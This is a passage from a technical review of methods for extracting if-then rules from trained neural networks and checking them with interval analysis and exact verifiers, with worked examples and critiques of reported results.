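*CGXplain* (2023) presents a method that selects rules by linear programming. In its experiments, ECLAIRE produced 10 to 20 times as many rules as this method on most data sets and over 100 times as many on the gamma-ray data. One version of the method uses the hidden layers, and the other uses only the network's outputs. Both versions found the same rules on easy tasks, including XOR, and using the hidden layers improved fidelity only as tasks got harder. This suggests that the surrogate's failure on XOR in the 2021 comparison came from C5.0, which adds one condition at a time. Neither of the two relevant inputs is informative alone, so C5.0 has no basis for choosing either as the first condition.

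*NEUROLOGIC* avoids layer-by-layer substitution, and its rule sets were shorter than those of C5.0, ECLAIRE and CGXplain on four of the same tasks. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which translates a network into a logic program, reports higher rule accuracy than ECLAIRE, REM-D and DeepRED across five network designs. In one design, ECLAIRE's accuracy ranged from 99.5% on one part of the data to about 65% on another. But *xDNN(ASP)* treats similar accuracy as a sign of high fidelity, and two classifiers can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. Each of these papers introduces the method that performs best in its own comparison, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

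### Exact rules for ReLU networks

DeepRED, REM-D and ECLAIRE learn from a sample of cases, so they don't guarantee that any rule is valid. NN2Rules, the exact method of Lal and Mithal, works from the weights instead. They illustrate it with a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). One hidden ReLU unit computes

n1 = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

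For a yellow tomato, the sum is at most −2, so n1 is 0. For a red tomato, n1 is 0 if the tomato is small and 1 otherwise. NN2Rules records this as a list of rules that each give a formula for n1. If the tomato is red, n1 = medium + big; otherwise, n1 = 0. It makes a similar list for the other hidden unit. Each combination of rules then gives a simple formula for the output unit's sum, and NN2Rules searches for the inputs that make the output unit fire. In the example, the network predicts "ripe" for red tomatoes that are medium or big.

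A unit with p inputs from the previous layer, each with n rules, has n^p combinations to consider. NN2Rules avoids checking them all by requiring every rule to list the features in a fixed order, without skipping any. Two rules are then compatible only if the shorter one is the beginning of the longer one, and their combination is the longer rule. After sorting, the program can merge two lists of n rules in one pass, and the result has at most 2n rules. But a rule that depends only on the last feature has to be repeated for each relevant combination of the earlier features.

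Lal and Mithal tested the method on four data sets, using networks with hidden layers of only six and three units. They also made shorter lists by dropping rules that applied to no training example. For comparison, they used a simple version of TREPAN that generated no artificial cases.

| | Adult income | Contraception | Nursery | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | 108,864 | 18,432 | 12,960 | 1,728 |
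| Exact rules | 12,802 | 2,064 | 280 | 182 |
| Rules in short list | 553 | 134 | 242 | 163 |
| Fidelity of short list | 99.2% | 95.9% | 98.5% | 94.5% |
| Fidelity of short list on the network's errors | 98.2% | 93.3% | 53.1% | 53.8% |
| Fidelity of TREPAN on the network's errors | 85.5% | 90.4% | 87.5% | 38.5% |

Describing a network with only nine hidden units took 12,802 exact rules, too many for anyone to read. On the nursery data, removing only 38 of the 280 rules reduced agreement on the network's mistakes from 100% to 53.1%. Lal and Mithal are therefore wrong to conclude that users can safely prune the lists, at least for someone who wants to understand those mistakes. They report no running times, so it's hard to tell how large a network the method could handle.

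### Searching one layer at a time

Substitution is worthwhile only if short rules describe the units in every layer. In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested this condition on convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition and apply the same small pattern detectors, called filters, across an image.

For each unit they study, the method chooses a threshold that turns its activation into "on" or "off", and does the same for each of its inputs. It then sorts the inputs by the size of their weights and considers only M-of-N rules whose conditions are the first N on this list. A unit with n inputs therefore has roughly n² candidates instead of exponentially many. The method picks the rule with the lowest value of

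L = E + βC

where E is the share of cases on which the rule and the unit disagree, C is the rule's complexity, and β sets how heavily complexity counts. To calculate C, the method counts the conditions the rule would have if written out as conjunctive rules, takes the logarithm, and divides by the highest value possible for that number of inputs.

One unit in a network for recognising clothes takes its input from a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. A 5-of-13 rule describes it with an error of 0.025, a 3-of-4 rule with an error of 0.043, and a single condition with an error of 0.13. The paper prints these errors as percentages, but they are probably fractions, because similar figures elsewhere in the text match its results table only if read as fractions. Their complexities are about 0.49, 0.14 and 0. With β = 0, the method chooses the 5-of-13 rule. With β = 0.1, the totals (error plus β times complexity)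 are about 0.074, 0.057 and 0.13, so it chooses the 3-of-4 rule.

The main experiments used three networks for recognising handwritten digits, each with two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and an output layer. In the two networks trained in the ordinary way, the 128-unit layer was the hardest to describe with short rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think that many of its inputs are too weak individually to include in a rule but have a large effect together. The first two layers were easier to describe, though only the output layer had rules that were both short and accurate. Tanh units allowed shorter rules than ReLU units, perhaps because tanh levels off at both ends and so behaves more like a switch.

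The third network learned its hidden layers by reconstructing images, without digit labels. Its hidden layers were generally easier to describe, but no rule of any complexity described its output layer accurately. The paper's abstract nevertheless calls the output layers of such networks "highly explainable".

Rules for the output layers of three ordinarily trained networks were very accurate:

| Images | Accuracy with β = 0 | Complexity | Accuracy with β = 0.1 | Complexity |
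|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| Digits | 99.6% | 0.7 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Clothes | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |

An output unit for one digit is probably off for about 90% of images, so a rule that always predicts "off" would be right about 90% of the time. The rules also take the previous layer's true activations as inputs, so these figures don't include errors carried over from earlier rules. They don't measure how well a complete chain of rules from pixels to digits would work, and that chain would have to pass through the 128-unit layer.

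The rules can also differ from the network much more on unusual images. Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 digit images so that the network misclassified all of them. When they replaced its output layer with rules, it classified 376 correctly. They present this as a possible defence against such attacks, but it also means the rules and the network disagreed on more than a third of these images.

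The paper suggests that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way of explaining a network's internal logic. Its experiments cover only a few small networks and one form of rule, which is too little to establish this. Sorting inputs by weight can also miss the best M-of-N rule when the inputs are correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are. More practically, the paper suggests extracting rules only from the output layer and using other methods to explain the hidden units that appear in those rules.

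## Searching for rules over the network's inputs

A search can also bypass the hidden units and look for rules that link the network's inputs directly to its output. This avoids substitution and the errors that build up from layer to layer, and the rules contain only inputs the reader knows. But the search has to cover many more possible rules, because the shortcuts for single units no longer apply.

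### How hidden layers enlarge the rule space

In a single unit, the sign of an input's weight shows whether requiring that input to be true or requiring it to be false can help. This may not hold in a network with hidden units, even a very small one. Suppose hidden unit h1 fires when x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5, h2 fires when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5, and the output unit fires when h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5. Every weight on an input is positive, yet making x1 true turns the output on when x2 is false and off when x2 is true. The rules for y = 1 are "x1 and not x2" and "x2 and not x1", so the search has to consider requiring each input to be true and requiring it to be false.

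The rule space for n inputs therefore returns to 3^n candidates. If rules may have at most k conditions, the number of candidates is

C(n,0) + 2·C(n,1) + 4·C(n,2) + … + 2^k·C(n,k)

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n inputs. For 20 inputs and three conditions, this gives 1 + 40 + 760 + 9,120 = 9,921 candidates, compared with 1,351 for a single unit. Allowing six conditions raises the number to about 3.1 million.

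The sizes of the weights don't help either, since no single number measures how much an input contributes. Only the ordering by generality still saves work, because once the search finds a valid rule, it can skip all longer versions of it.

A 1994 method by Tchoumatchenko and Ganascia, which Craven describes, uses the signs of the weights along each path from an input to an output to decide whether the input counts for a class, against it or neither. Each class gets one list of these conditions, and a case goes to the class with the most conditions satisfied. This requires no search, but it assumes that an input always pushes the output in the same direction. In the small network above, x1 has one positive path and one negative path, so any single label for x1 is wrong for half of the inputs.

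### Starting from the most general rule

A general-to-specific search starts with the rule that has no conditions, "everything is in the class", and adds conditions where the rule fails. We can illustrate two ways to do this by treating Craven's five-input unit as a network whose weights we can't see.

One way is to split the inputs repeatedly. The unit outputs 1 on 8 of its 32 possible inputs. Splitting on x1 produces 16 inputs with x1 false, which all give 0 and need no further work, and 16 with x1 true, half of which give 1. Further splits on x2, x3 and x5 eventually produce seven regions with a single answer each. Three of them give 1:

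- x1 and x2 and x3;
- x1 and x2 and not x3 and not x5;
- x1 and not x2 and x3 and not x5.

These rules cover the eight inputs without overlapping, but two of them contain an unnecessary condition. In the second rule, "not x3" only prevents overlap with the first rule, but a reader could wrongly conclude that x3 has to be false.

The other way is breadth-first search, which tests every rule with one condition, then every rule with two, and so on. It finds the unit's three maximally general rules within the first 131 candidates, which have up to three conditions. Without a limit on length, it can then skip only the 18 candidates that are longer versions of these rules, and it has to test the other 94 to establish that there are no more.

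### Saito and Nakano's method

Saito and Nakano's 1988 method is a breadth-first search that limits how many inputs a rule can require to be true and how many it can require to be false. With 20 inputs and a limit of two on each, there are 36,711 candidates.

The method also considers only combinations of conditions that occur in the training data. If no patient in the data has both a fever and a rash, the search skips "fever and rash" and every longer rule that contains it. How much work this saves depends on the data. If 20 inputs are each true half the time, 100 random cases contain practically every combination of three conditions, so the restriction saves almost no work. It saves more with medical records, because most patients lack most symptoms and combinations of several symptoms are much rarer. The restriction also limits what can be learned from the rules about how the network would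 treat an unusual patient.

The method tests a candidate rule by running the network only twice. In the first run, it sets the inputs that the rule requires to be true to 1 and all others to 0, and the network must assign the class. In the second run, it also sets to 1 the inputs that the rule requires to be false, and the network must not assign the class. For "x1 and x2 and not x5", the example unit's sums are 1 and −3, so the rule passes.

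Craven points out that this procedure can accept rules that are too general. This can happen if the example unit has a sixth input with a weight of −4, as in the SUBSET example, and the search allows only one "false" condition. The invalid rule "x1 and x2 and not x5" then passes because both runs leave x6 at 0. Limiting rule length normally makes a search miss rules, but with this test it also makes the search accept false ones.

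### Starting from a single case

A specific-to-general search starts with one example and the network's answer to it. Together they form a rule with a condition on every input, which is valid because it covers only that example. The search then removes conditions, or widens them if the inputs are numbers.

Take the case in which x1, x2 and x3 are true and x4 and x5 are false. The example unit's sum is 5, so it outputs 1. An obvious way to find out which conditions matter is to change one input at a time:

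| Change to the case | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x1 becomes false | −1 | 0 |
| x2 becomes false | 1 | 1 |
| x3 becomes false | 1 | 1 |
| x4 becomes true | 5 | 1 |
| x5 becomes true | 1 | 1 |

Only x1 seems to matter, which suggests the rule "if x1, then y = 1". However, this rule covers 16 inputs and is right on only eight of them. When x1 is true, y = 1 only if at least two of the conditions x2, x3 and "not x5" hold. All three hold in this case, so y stays 1 if any one of them fails, but not if two do. Changing one input at a time misses this because it never makes two conditions fail together.

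The table shows that x1 is necessary. A rule that covers this case but doesn't mention x1 would also cover the same case with x1 false, where the answer is different. Changing one input at a time therefore identifies conditions that every valid rule for the case must contain, but those conditions may not be enough to make a rule valid.

The remedy is to drop conditions cumulatively and test the whole remaining rule after each drop. If we drop x2 first, the rule stays valid. Dropping x3 as well would make it invalid, because the sum is −3 when x2 and x3 are both false, so x3 has to stay. "Not x4" can go, but "not x5" has to stay. The result is the valid rule "x1 and x3 and not x5".

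The result depends on the order:

| Dropped first among x2, x3 and "not x5" | Final rule |
|---|---|
| x2 | x1 and x3 and not x5 |
| x3 | x1 and x2 and not x5 |
| not x5 | x1 and x2 and x3 |

Each of these rules is maximally general, and finding one takes only five tests, one per condition. Once a test shows that a condition has to stay, it never needs testing again, because dropping other conditions only makes the rule more general. x2 appears in two of the three rules, but someone who sees only the first rule may conclude that x2 is irrelevant to the unit. To find all the rules, the search has to try different orders or different starting cases. Each test is also harder than changing one input at a time, because the search has to establish that the network gives the same answer on every input the rule covers.

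Thrun's search works this way for real-valued inputs, except that it widens conditions instead of dropping them. It tests each widened rule with validity interval analysis, which works with ranges of values rather than single inputs. For discrete inputs, Thrun used breadth-first search. According to Craven, Thrun described no search for data that mix the two kinds.

Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez (2003) also extract rules that give a range for each input, but they start from a target output and work backwards through the network. In their experiments on four data sets, a single rule covered 86% of the network's output in one case, and 64 rules covered all of it in others.

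### Orthogonal search

Orthogonal search-based rule extraction (OSRE), which Etchells and Lisboa introduced in 2006, changes one input at a time. *Time-to-event analysis with artificial neural networks* (Lisboa, Etchells and colleagues, 2008) describes how it works and extends it to continuous inputs.

OSRE starts from each training case that the network puts in the class of interest. For each input, it runs the network on every value while holding the other inputs fixed, and records which values keep the case in the class. It then combines these values into a box, which is a conjunctive rule such as "tumour stage 2 or 3, and grade 3, and any age". OSRE assumes that the network puts every case inside the box in the same class, although it has run the network only on cases that differ from the starting case in at most one input.

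This is the one-at-a-time error. In the example unit, OSRE turns the case with x1, x2 and x3 true and x4 and x5 false into the false rule "if x1, then y = 1". It finds correct rules when it starts from cases that meet only two of the three conditions x2, x3 and "not x5", because changing either of those two then changes the output. Starting from all eight inputs with output 1, it produces the unit's three correct rules and the false one.

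OSRE guards against the error only after it has formed a rule, by checking the rule on the training data. It calculates the rule's sensitivity, the share of cases in the class that the rule covers, and its specificity, the share of cases outside the class that it excludes. If the data contain each of the unit's 32 inputs once, "if x1" wrongly covers 8 of the 24 inputs outside the class. Its specificity is 67%, so it fails a filter set at 90%, the example level Lisboa and colleagues give.

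With other data, the false rule can pass. Suppose 1,000 training cases lie outside the class and x1 is true in only 50 of them. The specificity of "if x1" is then at least 95%. A later step tries higher thresholds and keeps the one that best balances sensitivity and specificity, which may or may not remove the rule. Running the network on a few random inputs inside each box would be a better safeguard. For "if x1", each of these inputs has a one in two chance of exposing the error.

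The check also compares the rules with the known outcomes of the cases, not with the network's answers, so a rule that accurately describes one of the network's mistakes counts as a bad rule.

For continuous inputs, OSRE moves from the minimum to the maximum in small steps, so it locates the edge of the class to within one step. The inputs don't have to be divided into ranges before training. However, the distance to the edge differs slightly for each starting case, so there can be as many rules as cases. Lisboa and colleagues remove rules that add no coverage and rank the others by how many new cases they cover. In their example, the top rule covers 62% of the class. The second covers only 30% but raises the total to 79%, so it ranks ahead of a rule that covers 54% but would raise the total only to 68%.

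They used the method to describe four risk groups among 1,156 breast cancer patients. One rule for the highest-risk group requires a grade 3 tumour at stage T2 to T4, a progesterone receptor count below 50%, and at least three affected lymph nodes.

| Risk group | Patients | Share covered by the group's rules | Share of covered patients who belong to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 606 | 88% | 100% |
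| 2 | 304 | 66% | 68% |
| 3 | 168 | 66% | 91% |
| 4 (highest) | 78 | 100% | 91% |

The rules describe the two extreme groups well. They miss a third of the patients in group 2, and a third of the patients they place in that group belong to other groups. The group sizes also differ from those the paper reports for its neural network, so it's unclear which model these rules describe.

### Rare exceptions

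An experiment with artificial data shows how long an incomplete rule can keep passing a check against data. *How to find simple and accurate rules for viral protease cleavage specificities* (Rögnvaldsson, Etchells and colleagues, 2009) used OSRE to study proteases, enzymes that cut proteins at particular places. In one artificial task, the enzyme cuts a chain of six amino acids if every position holds an allowed amino acid. The third must be proline and the fourth arginine. The first two positions each allow 8 of the 20 amino acids, and the last two each allow 18.

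From 100 training examples, OSRE extracted the rule "proline in third place and arginine in fourth". If all amino acids are equally common, this rule is right on only about 13% of the chains it covers (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9). It looks almost perfect on the training data because the researchers had balanced the data so that half of the chains were cut, and very few of the uncut chains happened to have proline and arginine in those positions. Even in a set of 100,000 examples, only 97 of the 49,998 uncut chains did, so the rule's specificity was 99.8%. From this largest set, OSRE recovered every condition except the one on the sixth position.

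The conditions are probably missing because the network did not learn them. When a single conjunctive rule defines the class and the network has learned it, changing one input at a time recovers the rule exactly. The training data contained so few exceptions that learning the other conditions would have done little to reduce the network's error. The short rule may therefore have described the network quite well but the enzyme badly.

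On real data for an HIV protease, five rules correctly classified 92.9% of the 746 chains from which the researchers had extracted them. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues call this figure "fidelity", but they measured it against laboratory results, so it doesn't show how often the rules agree with the network. On 3,261 chains published later, the rules correctly identified 64% of those the enzyme cuts and 86% of those it doesn't.

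### Searching for frequent combinations

Many searches cover only promising parts of the rule space and don't try to find every rule. One group uses association-rule mining, a technique for finding conditions that often occur together in a table of data. Its best-known algorithm, Apriori, first finds the single conditions that hold in at least a minimum share of cases. It then builds pairs from these conditions, triples from the frequent pairs, and so on. A combination can't be more frequent than its parts, so the algorithm can safely drop any combination that contains a rare part. To extract rules, a program adds the network's answer to each case and keeps the frequent combinations that nearly always come with the same answer.

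Saito and Nakano's restriction to the training data works the same way, with a minimum of one case. A higher minimum saves more work but can exclude every valid rule. If all 32 inputs of the example unit are equally common, two conditions hold in 25% of cases and three in 12.5%. With a minimum of 20%, the search stops at pairs and misses the valid rules, which all have three conditions. The best it can find for y = 1 is a rule like "x1 and x2", which is right 75% of the time.

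El Mekkaoui and colleagues list five entries for methods based on association rules. Four work on individual units, and only one extracts rules relating the network's inputs to its output.

### Anchors

Anchors explains a single decision by searching for a short rule that covers the case and under which the network nearly always gives the same answer. To estimate how often the answer stays the same, called the rule's precision, it keeps the inputs named in the rule fixed and varies the others at random. It adds conditions until the rule appears to reach a precision threshold set by the user, often 95%.

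If all inputs are equally common, then in the earlier case with x1, x2 and x3 true, "x1" has a precision of 50%, "x1 and x2" 75%, and "x1 and x2 and x3" 100%. A threshold of 95% therefore gives a valid rule, while a threshold of 70% allows "x1 and x2". Anchors varies the free inputs together, so it avoids the error that comes from varying them one at a time. It also considers only conditions that are true of the case, which leaves 2^n candidate rules instead of 3^n.

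A rule with 95% precision may be wrong on one in twenty of the inputs it covers, and the precision depends on how the method generates the varied inputs. The review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues classifies Anchors as a heuristic search and as a method that explains a whole network. The second classification seems wrong, since each rule starts from one case and applies only to the inputs it covers.

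### Evolving whole rule sets

Genetic search treats a complete rule set or tree as one candidate. It starts with a random population, scores each candidate, and creates new ones by combining and altering those that score well. *The Truth is in There* (Johansson, König and Niklasson, 2004) presents G-REX, which does this with genetic programming, the evolution of formulas and small programs. G-REX can produce decision trees as well as ordinary and fuzzy rules.

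Genetic search is attractive because users can choose what it rewards. The thesis *Rule extraction - the key to accurate and comprehensible data mining models* explains that G-REX's scoring function directly measures the quality of the extracted model. Scoring complete models can help with functions such as XOR, where learners that add one condition at a time, like C5.0, can fail. But a genetic search usually examines a tiny part of the space of possible models, and two runs on the same network can end with different rules.

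### NeuroRule in 2026

Kodavanti and colleagues published one such method, NeuroRule, in September 2026. It builds on EVOTER, which evolves rules directly from data. A condition in NeuroRule can compare an input with a threshold or with another input, and can multiply an input by a number or raise it to a power. Each run evolves a population of 100 rule sets for 200 generations.

A rule set classifies an input by weighted vote. Each rule whose conditions hold adds its weight to a class, and the class with the highest total wins. If no rule applies, a default rule determines the class. A reader therefore can't assume that a rule holds on its own, since other rules in the set may outweigh it.

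The main objective is agreement with the network's answers. In some runs, the researchers also minimized the number of conditions. In those runs, the search keeps every rule set for which no alternative is better on one objective and at least as good on the other, so the user can choose between closer agreement and fewer conditions.

When the original training data are missing, NeuroRule draws random values for each input between that input's minimum and maximum and records the network's answers. This still requires knowing the ranges. The researchers generated only as many artificial cases as the original data set contained, although a trained network can label far more with little computation.

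They tested the method on data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. For each dataset, they trained the network on patients whose measurements lay in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the distribution, and set aside those with extreme values. The table shows accuracy against the true diagnoses, averaged over these three splits. The original experiments had ten runs each.

| Patients | Network | Rules, agreement only | Rules, agreement and brevity | Rules without original data |
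|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, middle | 96.8% | 92.8% | 94.2% | 87.8% |
| Breast cancer, extreme | 87.8% | 92.7% | 93.1% | 88.7% |
| Heart disease, middle | 89.0% | 88.7% | 88.2% | 83.9% |
| Heart disease, extreme | 74.7% | 84.3% | 84.1% | 82.1% |
| Diabetes, middle | 73.4% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 70.2% |
| Diabetes, extreme | 70.2% | 70.5% | 70.6% | 69.9% |

Rewarding shorter rule sets cut the average number of conditions from 59 to 2 for breast cancer, from 108 to 6 for heart disease, and from 134 to 10 for diabetes, with almost no loss of accuracy. Genetic searches tend to accumulate conditions that have little effect, so an objective that rewards brevity is probably worth including.

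Kodavanti and colleagues also state that NeuroRule's rule sets are consistently shorter than EVOTER's, but their figures show this in only 11 of 18 comparisons. With the brevity objective, EVOTER's rules for diabetes were shorter in two of the three divisions. The accuracy figures for the middle group may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the brief rule set from each run by its accuracy on that group, which they define as accuracy on test data.

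The paper reports no fidelity on test cases, even though the search optimises agreement with the network. This is the larger problem for anyone who wants to understand the network. Some of the fidelity can be worked out from accuracy. In the 80% division for breast cancer, the network was right on every test patient in the middle group, so the rules' accuracy there equals their fidelity. It was 94.7%, for rule sets that averaged only 1.5 conditions, an impressively short description of a network with more than 1,500 weights.

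Fidelity must be lower in some tests on patients with extreme values. In the 95% division for heart disease, the network classified 71.9% of these patients correctly, while the rules that were evolved only to agree with it classified 85.7% correctly. The two therefore disagreed on at least 13.8% of these patients, and possibly on as many as 42.4%.

Without this measure, it is also hard to judge the rules evolved without the original data. Kodavanti and colleagues attribute the rules' lower accuracy to regions where the network had few training cases and learned poor boundaries. If so, the rules may be less accurate because they reproduce more of the network's mistakes, as an auditor would want.

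## Checking that a candidate rule holds

OSRE, Anchors and Saito and Nakano's method can all accept a rule that has exceptions, because they run the network on only some of the inputs the rule covers. Proving a rule means reasoning about all the inputs it covers at once, and there are infinitely many when the inputs are real-valued. The available tests differ in which of their results a user can trust.

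| Test | If the rule passes | If the rule does not pass | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled queries | Exceptions are probably rare | The rule is false, and the test has found an exception | The network's answers |
| Interval propagation | The rule is valid | Nothing follows | The weights |
| Exact solver | The rule is valid, apart from possible rounding and software errors | The rule is false, and the solver returns an exception, unless it ran out of time | The weights, and sometimes hours of computing |

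### What a few queries can establish

One query that contradicts a rule disproves it, but queries that agree with the rule only give an upper bound on how common exceptions are. If 1,000 random inputs covered by a rule all get the predicted answer, then with 95% confidence exceptions make up at most 0.3% of the covered inputs. Lowering that bound to 0.003% takes 100,000 queries. The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, so a rule tested on typical patients may still fail on unusual ones.

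Saito and Nakano test a candidate rule with two queries, only one of which the rule covers. Suppose, following an example of Craven's, that a network assigns a class exactly when x1 is true and x2, x3 and x4 are false, but the search allows at most two "false" conditions. The search will then consider the candidate "x1 and not x2 and not x3". The first query makes x1 true and everything else false, and the network assigns the class. The second also makes x2 and x3 true, and the network does not assign it. The candidate passes the test, although it wrongly assigns the class when x1 and x4 are true and x2 and x3 are false.

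For a single unit whose open inputs all have positive weights, the worst case for a rule that predicts y = 1 is when all of those inputs are false. In a network with hidden units, the worst value of one input can depend on the values of the others, so testing one fixed setting of the open inputs can't guarantee that the rule holds.

### Propagating intervals forward

Gallant's test, which Craven describes, uses ranges instead of single inputs. It fixes the inputs in the rule and lets every other input take any allowed value. It then calculates the lowest and highest possible activation of each hidden unit, followed by the lowest and highest possible output. If the whole output range lies on the side of the threshold that matches the rule's conclusion, the rule is valid. For a single unit, the test is exact and uses the same worst-case arithmetic as a subset search.

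With hidden units, the calculated range can be much too wide. Consider a network with one input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

h1 = s(10(x − 0.5))

h2 = s(10(0.5 − x))

Here s is the logistic function, and the network outputs 1 if h1 + h2 exceeds 0.5. When x changes, one hidden unit rises by as much as the other falls, so the sum is always 1. The rule "if x is between 0 and 1, then y = 1" is therefore valid.

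Each hidden unit ranges from 0.0067 to 0.9933. Gallant's test adds the two lowest values to get a minimum sum of 0.013, and the two highest to get a maximum of 1.987. This range includes values on both sides of 0.5, so the test is inconclusive. A sum of 0.013 is impossible because h1 is lowest at x = 0 and h2 is lowest at x = 1, but the test treats the two units as independent.

The test never accepts an invalid rule, but as Craven notes, it can lead to rules that are too specific. In the example, it does confirm the rule for x up to 0.5, where h2 is at least 0.5 and h1 is at least 0.0067. By symmetry, it also confirms the rule for x from 0.5 upwards, so a search would report two rules when one would be enough.

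### Validity interval analysis

Thrun's validity interval analysis assumes that the rule is wrong and looks for a contradiction. In the example, it assumes that h1 + h2 is at most 0.5. Since h2 is at least 0.0067, h1 can be at most 0.4933, which requires x to be at most 0.497. The same argument with the units swapped requires x to be at least 0.503. No x meets both requirements, so the rule is valid.

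The general algorithm uses linear programming, a standard technique for finding the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. It works as follows:

1. Give every unit an interval for its activation. The rule's conditions determine the intervals of the inputs, the opposite of its conclusion determines the interval of the output, and the hidden units start with 0 to 1.
2. Convert each interval in a layer into an interval for the unit's weighted sum, by applying the activation function in reverse. All constraints on the activations in the layer before are now linear.
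3. Forward phase: find the smallest and largest weighted sum that each unit can have, and narrow its interval accordingly.
4. Backward phase: find the smallest and largest activation that each unit in the layer before can have, given the intervals of the units it feeds into, and narrow those intervals too.
5. Repeat this for all layers until the constraints contradict each other or the intervals stop shrinking.

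A contradiction proves the rule. If the intervals stop shrinking without one, the question remains open.

Repeating the passes matters when the margin is small. If the example network's threshold were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the first pass would only narrow x to between 0.29 and 0.71. Both hidden units would be at least 0.107 in that range, which would narrow x further, and the fifth pass would reach a contradiction.

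The method accepts any linear constraint, so it can also test M-of-N rules. For example, "at least 2 of (x1, x2, x3)" becomes x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ 2. It can also test whether one output exceeds all the others, which is necessary for networks with several classes.

The analysis can still fail to confirm a valid rule, because it treats each pair of neighbouring layers separately and ignores how hidden units vary together. Suppose the example network had two copies of each hidden unit and output 1 when the four activations added up to more than 1.5. The total is always 2, so the network would always output 1. But if three of the units were at 0.0067, the fourth could be as high as 1.48 without the total exceeding 1.5, and no unit's activation gets that high. Assuming that the rule is wrong therefore doesn't narrow the range of any unit, and the analysis ends without an answer. Splitting the range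 of x at 0.5 and analysing each half separately solves the problem here too.

### The robot arm

Thrun tried the method on a network that predicted the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its five joints. The network had five hidden units and learned from 8,192 examples. Some combinations of angles would push the tip into the table the arm stood on, and Thrun wanted rules that separate safe combinations from unsafe ones. Each search started from a random combination that no earlier rule covered, and widened the range of each angle as long as validity interval analysis confirmed the rule.

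Starting from angles of 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°, the search removed eight of its ten initial limits and found that the arm is safe whenever the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°. This rule covers 17.1% of all angle combinations. Searches that started with the arm close to the table produced much narrower rules.

| Rules extracted | Average share of combinations covered by one rule | Share covered by all of them together |
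|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

Thrun also writes that about 11 rules cover more than half of the combinations. This conflicts with the figures above, in which 100 rules cover just under half. Either way, covering the rest takes far more rules, since the last 9,000 add only 23 percentage points. The boundary between safe and unsafe combinations is curved, so no finite number of rules of this kind can cover every combination. All 10,000 rules are valid, but they don't determine the network's answer for nearly one combination in six.

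### Exact solvers

Modern solvers resolve the remaining uncertainty by splitting the problem until every part has an answer. This works especially well for ReLU networks. A ReLU unit either passes on its weighted sum or outputs 0, so once we fix which of the two each unit does, the whole network is a linear formula. Linear programming can then check whether any input covered by the rule breaks it. But 20 hidden units allow about a million combinations, so solvers calculate bounds first, much as Gallant and Thrun did, and split a unit into its two cases only where the bounds don't settle the question.

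*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 such tools on 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looked for a counterexample and then calculated bounds, without splitting the problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, partly because it took part in 17 sets of questions and the winner in 24. Trying to refute a rule before trying to prove it therefore takes little computation and is often enough to settle the question.

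The competition's networks ranged from about 100 to 138 million parameters. The table shows a selection:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the solver had to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 | Stability within a region of states |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Two safety properties over all permitted states |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Properties of parts of the input space |
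| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The same answer when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Various properties, including if-then rules about ranges |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | The same answer after changes to between one and all pixel values |

These sizes have limited relevance to rule extraction because the questions about large image classifiers concern tiny changes to a single picture, while an extracted rule is supposed to cover a large part of the input space. The networks checked over every permitted state had a few thousand parameters and at most six inputs. Even small changes to pictures can be too hard to check. On six image classifiers trained to withstand such changes, α,β-CROWN failed to answer 5% of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each,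 and 14% of those about the most difficult network.

Solvers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample they had reported finding. The winner did so once, and the fourth-place tool did so 94 times. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. Ladner and colleagues therefore hope to require proofs that another program can verify.

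Rounding can also make the network's answer differ from the solver's when two outputs are almost equal, because many solvers use exact arithmetic while the network in use rounds at every step. Requiring the solver to prove that the predicted class wins by at least a small margin helps prevent this.

### Prophecy

Thrun suggested that one could also take candidate rules from a decision tree and check them. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that does something similar, using an exact solver called Marabou to check the rules. The conditions in its rules concern the activations of one layer inside the network rather than its inputs.

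Prophecy runs the network on training data, records the activations in one layer, and trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from them. Every path to a leaf whose examples all have the same answer becomes a candidate rule. For a given class, Prophecy picks the rule that applies to the most training examples. It then uses the verifier Marabou to check, for each other class, whether an input covered by the rule could get a higher score for that class than for the one the rule predicts.

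To make these questions easier, Prophecy restricts every input and every unit in the layer to the range of values it took in the training examples that satisfy the rule. The proof therefore does not cover every input that satisfies the rule. For example, it excludes a new image that meets all the rule's conditions but has a pixel value outside the range for that pixel.

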